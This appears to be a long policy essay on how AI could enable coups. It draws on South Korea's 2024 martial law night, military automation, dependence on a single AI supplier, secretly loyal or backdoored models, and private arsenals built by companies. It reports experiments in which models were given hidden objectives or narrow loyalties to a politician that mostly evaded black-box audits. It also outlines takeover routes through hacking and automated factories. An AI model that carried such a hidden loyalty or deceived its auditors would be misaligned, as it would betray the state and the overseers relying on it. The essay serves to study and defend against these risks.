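Soldiers elsewhere followed their orders more readily. Ten armed agents from the Defense Intelligence Command entered the National Election Commission's offices at Gwacheon, south of Seoul. Their guns were unloaded, though the criminal court observed that the staff could not have known this. Troops at the commission restricted access, took on-duty staff's phones and filmed the computer systems. Counterintelligence teams set out to arrest politicians from a list of 14 names, starting with the speaker and the leaders of the two main parties, but arrested nobody.

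The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to what it called the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The commanders had sent their troops rather than openly mutiny, and some had passed on orders they doubted. Their conduct resembles the foot-dragging that Feaver calls shirking more than principled refusal, and part of it may have been confusion about a mission nobody had explained. Soldiers were more compliant at the election commission, which had no crowd outside and no lawmakers inside, so their reluctance may have depended on seeing whom they would have to fight.

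### What obedient machines would have changed

Automation could have changed the planning as well as the events of the night. Kim told his commanders little because he feared they would resist or leak the plan, so they only half understood their missions. With obedient machines, he could have prepared precise instructions weeks ahead. But somebody would have had to enter and test those instructions, and that person could also have leaked the plan.

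Clearing the helicopters is probably the step where very simple automation could have made the most difference. An automated system might have cleared them as soon as the request came in, and the troops could then have landed shortly after 11 p.m., just as the police were beginning to let lawmakers through the gates. Colonel Kim was able to delay the troops just by asking an ordinary question and waiting for an answer, without having to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

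Ending martial law requires 151 votes, a majority of all 300 Assembly members. Since 190 voted to end it, the troops would have had to keep out or remove 40 of them to defeat the motion. A few dozen machines that held the entrances, or entered the chamber when Yoon gave the order, could plausibly have done it. Neither reluctance to hurt a lawmaker nor fear of prison would have held them back. The crowd might still have stopped the machines, or the machines might have killed people, which the human soldiers did not do that night.

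The vote alone might not have ended martial law. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, Yoon told Lee to carry on even if the motion passed, and suggested that he could declare martial law a second or third time. The lawmakers had no force of their own and won because soldiers and ministers accepted their vote, whereas machines that obeyed only Yoon would have stayed in place.

The evidence from that night suggests that obedient machines could well have prevented the vote, but it doesn't show that Yoon would have kept power. He would have held a building in Seoul while the rest of a large human army, the civil service and the courts decided what to do. If Singh is right about coups, the sight of a captured parliament might have persuaded many of them that Yoon had won, although a massacre on live television might have persuaded them that he had not.

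Machines trained to obey both the law and the president would have had a difficult problem. South Korea's president has the power to declare martial law, and the criminal court held that doing so is not ordinarily insurrection but becomes so when the purpose is to paralyse a body such as the Assembly. The judges took 14 months and 1,234 pages to reach their decision. They could rely on the wording of the decree and the troops' missions. Both existed that night, but an AI system would have had to put them together within minutes, while its commander-in-chief offered another explanation. The courts have also been split on the duty to disobey. In a separate case about false statements that Yoon had told his press secretary to prepare, the trial judges held that aides were not exempt from following such an instruction. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on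 appeal* reports that the Seoul High Court disagreed, ruling that officials need not follow unlawful instructions.

The courts have since made obedience riskier for officers. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yeo In-hyung, who had led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, to 18 years in prison, and Lee to 15. Three others received between nine and 12 years. Kwak, who had testified about Yoon's order, got nine. The next South Korean general who receives such an order will know about these sentences. Prison sentences do not deter a machine, though they might worry the people who deploy it.

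Human forces can also be loyal to one man. In January 2025, the presidential security service blocked investigators who came to arrest the impeached Yoon. The Supreme Court later upheld a seven-year sentence against him that covered this episode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). But the guards had twelve days to reconsider. Investigators returned on 15 January and detained him after many of the guards had stopped resisting. An automated guard with fixed instructions would have blocked both attempts.

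### How far military automation has gone

No army in late 2026 has machines that could have done the soldiers' work in Seoul. The most autonomous weapons have narrow tasks. For example, once the crew switches them on, some ships' guns can detect and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The drones that armed forces describe as AI-enabled mostly still have pilots, according to *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026). They use narrow AI instead of the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. People also have to launch them. Someone switches on a small first-person-view drone, which its pilot flies through a camera, and a crew loads a larger attack drone onto a catapult.

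Automation is moving faster in headquarters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Several contractors have partnered with AI companies to bring frontier models into such tools. The Pentagon also wants to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all its services, with AI sorting the incoming information for commanders. Progress on this project has been uneven, and in 2025 Congress's audit office was still recommending that the department devise a framework to guide the project's spending and measure its results.

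A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is department policy, a later secretary could rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It deals mainly with weapons that malfunction or attack the wrong target, and it has no specific test for a robot that works as designed but carries out a president's illegal order inside the United States.

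In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. He asked for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and for AI agents to help manage battles, from planning through attack. The strategy also lets officials waive internal rules that delay AI projects, but not statutes. These measures do not deploy robots against a legislature, but they show the haste that Davidson and colleagues worry about, in a country that was not fighting a major war.

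### Slow procurement and human crews

Steckler, who once commanded a company with attack helicopters, thinks armed forces are much harder to take over than many people in AI safety suppose. The American military has over two million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is guarded, offline and operated by people. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, and he says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

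Replacing all this equipment would take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Pentagon's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligent AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them while people became more alert to the danger.

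His argument, however, is about a rogue AI that overthrows governments for its own purposes. Such an AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and find humans careless enough to let it. A president planning an executive coup already wants power, and he commands the army by law. Keeping a helicopter disconnected from the internet protects it well against hackers but hardly at all against the president, who can order its crew to take off.

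The crews and slow procurement are real obstacles to a coup leader, but he might not need to replace two million troops. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to build an automated personal guard. They cite the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American military, as a channel with less oversight than usual. Steckler's examples also concern hardware that took decades to replace, whereas an army can install new command software in its headquarters long before it has any robot infantry.

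### The engineers behind an automated government

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Dictators have always had trouble with capable subordinates, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Many promote loyal mediocrities instead and govern badly as a result. AI appears to offer a way out, since a ruler could use it to watch or replace his subordinates. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucracy. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

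Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI forces that cannot refuse an order would only change whom the ruler depends on. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and he cannot judge their work. They could decide which warnings reach him, delay the camera feeds by a few hours, or let a recognition system fail on the day a challenger moved against him. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guard that protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them for a rival. If a ruler rents his AI from abroad, its engineers also answer partly to another government.

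Their evidence that rulers already feel this dependence comes from Russia. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from military service and subsidised mortgages, and it exempted IT workers from the mobilisation that autumn. These measures show that the Kremlin valued its programmers, but not that they have any power over it, since a government at war has many reasons to want to keep them.

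The objection is strong against the idea of a ruler who needs nobody, but it gives less reason to think constitutional government would survive. A conscript army draws on the whole population, whereas a ruler could pay a few dozen engineers well, watch them closely and choose them for their politics. Engineers who did betray the ruler might hand the machines to another would-be ruler instead of to parliament. A seizure of parliament can also be over in three hours, so engineers who let the system decay over several months would be too late. Davidson and colleagues add that AI may eventually do the engineering as well, although Gunitsky doesn't expect such systems to run themselves in the foreseeable future.

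### Why partial automation may suffice

Steckler and, separately, Gunitsky and Schneier show that full automation is distant and perhaps unattainable. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup doesn't require it. A leader who could not make the army's AI fight for him might still use it to keep other units from intervening, and a small force of his own might then be enough.

Automation helps a plotter even if it replaces only some of the people. If it replaces 15 of the 20 officers in the earlier example and does their work reliably, the chance that everyone left obeys rises from about 12 per cent to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This does not require robot soldiers. The 15 could hold staff posts like Colonel Kim's in Seoul, approving flights, relaying orders and assigning vehicles, which command software is already beginning to do.

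The five who remain could still defeat the plan, especially if they are the ones who would have to use force. Automation might make them more careful, if each knew that nobody else was left to object, or it might leave them knowing too little to object, if they saw only a routine order to launch a drone. To keep this check, an army would have to make sure that the remaining crews knew their mission and that no one person could remove them.

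Seizing power also takes fewer people than keeping it. A new ruler immediately needs taxes, electricity and policing, and civil servants and workers can strike. Davidson and colleagues think that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, but that would require automating the whole economy, which is far more than a small armed unit needs. Until then, a ruler who seized parliament with machines would still have to persuade or frighten many people into working for him.

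## Armed forces that depend on one AI supplier

An army that automates comes to depend on whoever makes its AI, even if every soldier stays loyal. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations* (2026), an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that one company's lead in AI could grow until the police and the armed forces had no other supplier. That company would be a controlling developer, with a kind of power that Cotra thinks only states should have.

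### Cotra's argument

Cotra expects states to need AI to counter others who use it, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Attackers can now use AI to find flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and repair them first. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down a particular person. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

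Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in AI capability for the past couple of years, and Cotra regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. She argues that if AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up, the same few months could separate systems of very different ability. Rival systems would then be too weak to guard against the leader's, and she writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

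The company could sell its AI to the state after training it to obey the company's chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

The claim that defence will need AI is already fairly convincing for software. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before other developers built similarly capable models. This was probably responsible, but it meant that a private company chose who could prepare first.

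However, defenders don't necessarily need the best AI, because they have their own source code, can run a weaker model for longer, and can unplug a machine. Heavy use of AI also doesn't prove dependence on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and that 64 per cent of federal employees use AI at least several times a week. Most of these employees' work could presumably continue without AI, though more slowly. Whether a state would need one particular company's AI depends on how far ahead that company is.

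### What a four-month lead is worth

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate, from a then-unpublished paper by Davidson, of a 40 per cent chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring three years of progress at recent rates. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. The estimate counts only software improvements, so more or better chips would add to that progress.

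Three years of progress in four months is nine times the usual speed. If the second company matches everything the leader does after a four-month delay, the leader is four months of progress ahead at the usual speed. At nine times that speed, the same delay puts the leader three years of progress ahead.

Research has sped up since then, though by much less. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic, with help from its internal AI, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (cited in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). At that speed, a four-month lead is worth eight months of progress at the earlier rate. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in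 February 2026.

People still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues relate this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when one part of it does not. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research could become nine times as fast only if the part that stays at human speed took up no more than a ninth of the original time. This suggests that companies are far from a ninefold speed-up, but also that they have a strong incentive to remove the last human steps, which now cause most of the delay. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect to do this between 2027 and 2028.

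The 2026 evidence makes the direction of Cotra's argument more believable than it was in 2025, but it can't confirm or refute the 40 per cent estimate, because that estimate starts from a point no company has reached.

A large gap might also be brief. In the example, the second company reaches the leader's present level after four months, however fast both are moving. The leader would have to use those months to stop its rival from catching up. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader might do this by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry prediction that an early advantage could become "a durable lead in AI itself", although AI companies have commercial reasons to say so.

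The lead among AI developers has changed often so far. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in March 2024, OpenAI had it back by May, and Google took it in August. But the group of leaders is small. According to Davidson and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by April 2025.

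Davidson and colleagues also give reasons why the group of leading developers might grow. In one database, the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020 came from four organisations, while those released since came from more than twenty. Each year, the cost of training a leading model grows about 2.5-fold, but the compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls by a factor of three, so poorer developers can often match today's best model a year or two later. Davidson and colleagues still think rising costs, faster research and government centralisation are more likely to shrink the group.

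Public rankings may understate the leading company's advantage because they include only released models. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but had not released it when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies will keep more of their best systems for internal use, because automated research favors those already ahead. An army that watched only the public rankings might be slow to notice that it depended on one supplier.

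### Cutting off the service

Ukraine's army has already fought a war using Starlink, a satellite internet network that one company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, could switch off. Starlink began serving Ukraine in late February 2022, after a Russian cyberattack disrupted another satellite network and a Ukrainian minister appealed to Musk on Twitter. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to direct artillery and drones.

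Accounts differ on how one businessman, Elon Musk, stopped a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea that September. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones on their way to the fleet lost contact and washed ashore. Musk answered that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to enable it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

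Another allegation is unresolved. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to the report, troops lost contact with each other and an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the allegation is true, the shutdown did some harm but did not decide the campaign, since Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

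Starlink shows that a supplier can stop an army from carrying out some operations, but SpaceX never gained command of Ukrainian soldiers. The power to stop an army may be enough in a coup, because plotters with a small force mainly need the rest of the army to stay where it is. If loyal units planned their movements with one company's AI, a few hours without it could keep them in barracks. The company might cut the service for its own purposes, or a president attempting an executive coup might order it to.

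Commanders notice at once when a service disappears, which gives a state some protection. The US government also has legal power over American AI companies that Ukraine never had over SpaceX. Ukraine's position improved when the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in June 2023. For months before that, Ukraine had relied partly on the goodwill of SpaceX, which had complained about the cost. But contracts and courts take weeks to work, which is too slow if a coup is decided in one night.

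### Deciding what the model will do

A supplier influences how an army uses its model even without cutting off service, because the developer's training largely determines which requests the model refuses and how it weighs conflicting instructions. Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow, so an army can at least object to them before buying.

Other influences are harder to see. xAI's Grok 4, a widely used model, consulted the opinions of Musk, who controlled the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions the case. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. Users noticed it within days of the model's release in July 2025 because Grok displayed its searches. Far fewer people would be looking for a similar bias in a planning tool on a classified network,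 although Banerjee and Aarne think standard tests would find a consistent political slant fairly easily.

The limits a developer sets on how its model can be used could protect a constitution or undermine one. A model that refused to help soldiers arrest legislators would hinder an executive coup. But the company that trained it to refuse would also be deciding what a lawful army may do, and officers can reasonably object to discovering a limit in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about limits of this kind, and a federal judge was not persuaded that the company's disagreement over them made it a saboteur.

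### Secret loyalty and the attempts to detect it

A secretly loyal model would be the most dangerous of these products, because the army would have no reason to complain about it until it was too late. Banerjee and Aarne think today's models don't understand their situation well enough, or act independently enough, to scheme for somebody across many different circumstances. But they think it is already feasible to give a model a simpler hidden behaviour that appears only in particular conditions.

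Researchers test for this by preparing models with hidden behaviours and asking auditors to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the successful teams could also examine its internal numbers and training data.

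Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They prepared 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

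The investigator model succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. On the most resistant group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Tools that examined the target model's internals did worse than the best questioning tools, partly because the investigator often drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

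These figures are weak evidence about loyalty in particular, because some behaviours were much harder to detect than others. Using only conversation, the investigator caught models with an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. An army would also need to know that one of its ten suspicions was correct, and which one.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to the coup problem by testing loyalty to a named politician in three small open models. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit the politician in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met certain conditions, and almost never in other conversations. The auditors could question the models but not look inside them, and Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew in advance.

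| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| That it might be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| The conditions in which the loyalty appeared | 0% |
| The politician it served | 0–17%, depending on model and method |

The chance of detecting the loyalty is higher than the figures in the last row, because those give the share of individual answers that reveal it, and the auditors collected 30 answers for each model and method. If one answer in ten reveals the loyalty, 30 independent answers have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that does. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for when they checked the answers by hand. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it knew both the politician and the conditions.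 Even then, the unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated how suspicious samples of the data looked. In the easiest of three tests, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were part of the tampering, and in the hardest, one of three was. The numbers are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker might evade the check. They did not try methods that look inside the model.

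A secretly loyal model must serve somebody in particular, which the position paper on secret loyalties regards as an advantage for the defence. An army could list suspects, including the supplier's chief executive, foreign governments and its own head of state, and test the model for loyalty to each. Testing 20 suspects in 50 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 20,000 conversations for every version of the model. A defence ministry may be able to afford that, but the tests would find nothing if they left out whoever the model serves or the situations in which its loyalty shows.

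The ministry also needs the supplier's cooperation, since the supplier holds the training data. Davidson and colleagues add that if one company were far ahead, its own staff might be the only people with the expertise to audit its models. Human oversight inside the companies is also limited. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. They also write that standard tests recently failed to distinguish a deliberately misaligned model from models in ordinary use.

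None of these experiments tested a frontier model in military use or a secretly loyal model capable of long-term planning. But they suggest that an army could not rule out a narrow secret loyalty just by questioning the finished model. Defence officials have strong reason to check whether a model favours a chief executive or a foreign state, but officials whom the president can dismiss have less reason to check whether it favours the president, and might not look as hard.

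### Breaking into military systems

Someone who had not built an army's AI might still take control of it by hacking. Davidson and colleagues describe a president with exclusive access to the best cyber capabilities, whose army has replaced many soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks many military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A company with the same advantage could try this too.

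Breaking into enough systems at once would be implausible if each had its own weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues worry, however, that one company's AI might design most of them in a hurry and reuse the same software, so that a few flaws would affect the majority. Military software already has many flaws. In 2018 Congress's audit office reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017.

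AI has become much better at finding such flaws. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos could discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself and carry out attacks in several stages. An attacker who gets into a military network may steal plans or shut down a supply system, but can command only the machines that take orders from software alone. Armies still have few of those, so hacking is far from enough to seize one. For now, it could help a coup by causing confusion at the right moment, and the danger of outright takeover will grow with the number of autonomous weapons.

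### Rival suppliers, military networks and older equipment

Buying AI from several companies helps most against a loss of service and is less reliable against secret loyalty. Suppose an army has three suppliers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of delivering a compromised model. The chance that all three are compromised is only one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14 per cent, nearly three times as high as with a single supplier. Davidson has suggested that a coup could succeed with a tenth of an army's AI if the rest does nothing. If so, one compromised supplier could be enough, and the other systems would have to be ready to resist.

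The suppliers must also be independent of one another. Davidson and colleagues point out that competing defence contractors might all use the leading company's AI to design their products, because they could not keep up otherwise. A flaw or hidden loyalty in that AI might then reach the army through several contractors at once.

Cotra also thinks that keeping several companies at the same level is hard, and that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two other rules, which an independent body would have to enforce. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

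The rule about sales would prevent the leading developer from keeping its best AI to itself, but it would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone before others had repaired their software. Delaying sales of the most dangerous abilities would solve part of this problem, but it would also give the developer back part of its lead. The rule about training addresses the danger more directly, although the auditing experiments suggest that an inspector would find it hard to confirm compliance by examining only the model.

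An army can also run a copy of the model on its own network. American forces already use commercial models on classified networks. Once the army has the weights and enough compute, the supplier can't stop the model remotely unless it has kept some means of access. Ukraine did not have this option with Starlink, because it could not copy SpaceX's satellites. But the copy will contain any secret loyalty that the original had, and it will become outdated without updates. If research ran at nine times its old speed, a copy that missed four months of updates would lack what used to be three years of progress. Moving the model onto a military network also gives power to whoever controls that network, and an executive planning a coup might welcome losing a supplier who could object.

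Older equipment protects against both the AI supplier and hackers. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The offline helicopters and tanks that Steckler describes are useful for the same reason. They would not save a country from a foreign army with far better AI, which is why Cotra expects every state to automate eventually. Defending a parliament is easier, and troops with rifles, trucks and ordinary radios could still do it if they had kept practising without the AI.

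## Whether a company could field military force of its own

Older equipment would protect an army from its AI supplier's software, but not from weapons the supplier had built for itself. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company could build up force rapidly and in secret, then stage a coup even if the armed forces had bought no AI. The company would automate its own research and use the AI to design machines. Robots would then build and run factories, which would eventually produce weapons. Anyone who raises a private army today needs many people for a long time, and some of them would reveal the plan. If machines did the designing and manufacturing, no employees would be left to warn the government.

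Davidson and colleagues think it would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to try to acquire a secret arsenal from the start. They worry more about a company that grows openly until it dominates industry and turns to weapons only when the government challenges it. In either case, the company would have to convert a very large amount of AI thinking into physical force.

### What the worker estimate assumes

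The estimate of one million to ten billion human-equivalent workers in 2030 begins with chips. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume that the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice:

10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second.

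Dividing this by the high and low estimates for a human brain gives the number of workers in the first row of the table. AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each AI worker is worth almost five human employees. The last row is based on the assumption that the company can spare a tenth of its compute for weapons research, since it also has customers to serve and new models to train.

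| | Brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second | Brain at 10¹³ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent workers | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Adjusted for working hours | 5 million | 50 billion |
| A tenth of them on weapons research | 500,000 | 5 billion |

Davidson and colleagues claim that one AI developer could put more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. They cite an estimate of about 20 million full-time researchers worldwide, in all fields. If 2 million of them work on military technology, they do 20 million years of labour in a decade. The company would need 40 years to match that with 500,000 AI workers, but about a day and a half with 5 billion. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on how much computation a brain does, since a lower estimate implies more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues favour the larger workforce,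 because they think recent AI progress points to the lower brain estimates and because automated research would probably find ways to run AI with less computation.

The table also assumes that AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. If it needed a hundred times as many operations, every number would be a hundred times smaller. The chip forecast is less uncertain than the rest, and nobody could hide that many chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 million of them would need 70 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of average electricity use in the United States. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the actual figure would be lower, but the government would still know who was using the power.

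### From designs to working weapons

Human and AI engineers both have to wait for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple model to estimate how much this matters for technology in general. In the model, research effort combines thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical resources such as laboratories, with a weight of 0.3. Progress rises with effort to the power 0.75 because research has diminishing returns. If laboratories didn't matter, making progress ten times faster at the outset would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 22 times as much thinking. With a fixed stock of laboratories, it would take 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)), or about 80 times as much. That difference would matter little to a company with billions of AI workers.

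But the formula lets extra thinking make up for any shortage of equipment, which is more believable for software than for a weapon that has to work against an army. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects physical laboratories, manufacturing lines and test ranges to become the scarce inputs to defence technology once intelligence is abundant. Nobody has a good estimate of how much delay these shortages would cause. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), many people have asked how capable AI will become, but almost nobody has worked out how long a given number of AI workers would take to build a particular technology. Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt, which was about solar power.

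### Materials, factories, electricity and tests

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who made that attempt, also estimates how fast automated industry could grow. He uses official 2017 tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and assumes AI that can do any remote job and can therefore also operate machines. An economy that needed no human labour could then double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction. The first doubling of total output would still take several years, because the economy would start with few robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce.

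These figures describe a whole country in an investment boom. A single company trying to stay hidden would have a harder time, because outsiders would see part of the work at every step.

Buying metal, motors and batteries for robots would reveal little about a company's purpose, because cars contain much the same materials. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers. A secret buyer would push up these prices, which all its competitors watch, and so reveal a good deal about the scale of its project. Explosives would be much harder to explain, because governments already license them.

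*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, ignoring permits. Its fastest example, Tesla's plant in Shanghai, took ten months. A company that could make 10,000 robots a year and wanted to make a million a year would have to double its capacity between six and seven times. That would take between six and seven years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, and more than 16 years at the rate in a toy example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which automated factories double every two and a half years. Outside investors and existing factories could shorten this a great deal, but more people would then know about the expansion. Satellites would photograph the buildings, but the images wouldn't show what the robots inside were making.

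Both the factories and the chips would need electricity. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A company that drew on the grid would have to ask a utility for a connection, and one that built its own power stations would need land, fuel or fields of solar panels.

Testing is probably the hardest step to disguise. A company can do much of the early testing in simulation, but eventually it has to try the weapon outdoors and find out how it performs against defences that armies keep secret. A company with a defence contract could do this legally, on a military range, with officials watching. The officials would see the weapon but not necessarily know how many more the company had made, so an inspector would need to count what leaves the factory as well as approve the design.

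### How many people would know

Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But any of those workers could expose a company's secret. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, disagree about how many workers would remain. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and robots could keep themselves running and growing without human labour. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. Until then, Cotra suggests, a few thousand people directed by AI might be enough to do the remaining physical jobs. Lee expects tens of millions, because every mine, telephone pole and crawl space has some task that a robot can't finish. He also doubts that AI would know the unwritten tricks that keep a chip factory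 working.

They were discussing a whole civilisation, and an arsenal would need far fewer people. Suppose that 1,000 outsiders know enough to raise the alarm, and that each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that nobody raises it that year is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If automation cuts the number of outsiders to 50, the chance rises to about 78 per cent for one year and 47 per cent for three. On these numbers, a company could keep its secret for a while without automating everything, but it would have only about an even chance of keeping it for three years, which is how long a factory might take to build if work went slowly. For a warning to have any effect, it would also have to reach an official who believed it.

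### Steckler's objection and the robots of 2026

Steckler writes that an AI might build its own arsenal by constructing automated factories, taking over existing ones, or persuading enough people to do the manufacturing. He thinks the physical obstacles would take a long time to overcome. But he had a rogue AI in mind, and a company could start more easily because it can lease land, hire engineers, and open a factory without arousing suspicion. A company is also easier to stop, because its directors can be identified and found.

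Robot production supports Steckler for now. Counts of humanoid robots differ by almost a factor of two. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports a little over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, or 97 per cent of the world total, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The two counts may use different definitions. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled machines from its total of about 18,000 humanoids built by August, according to *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (Gasgoo, 2026).

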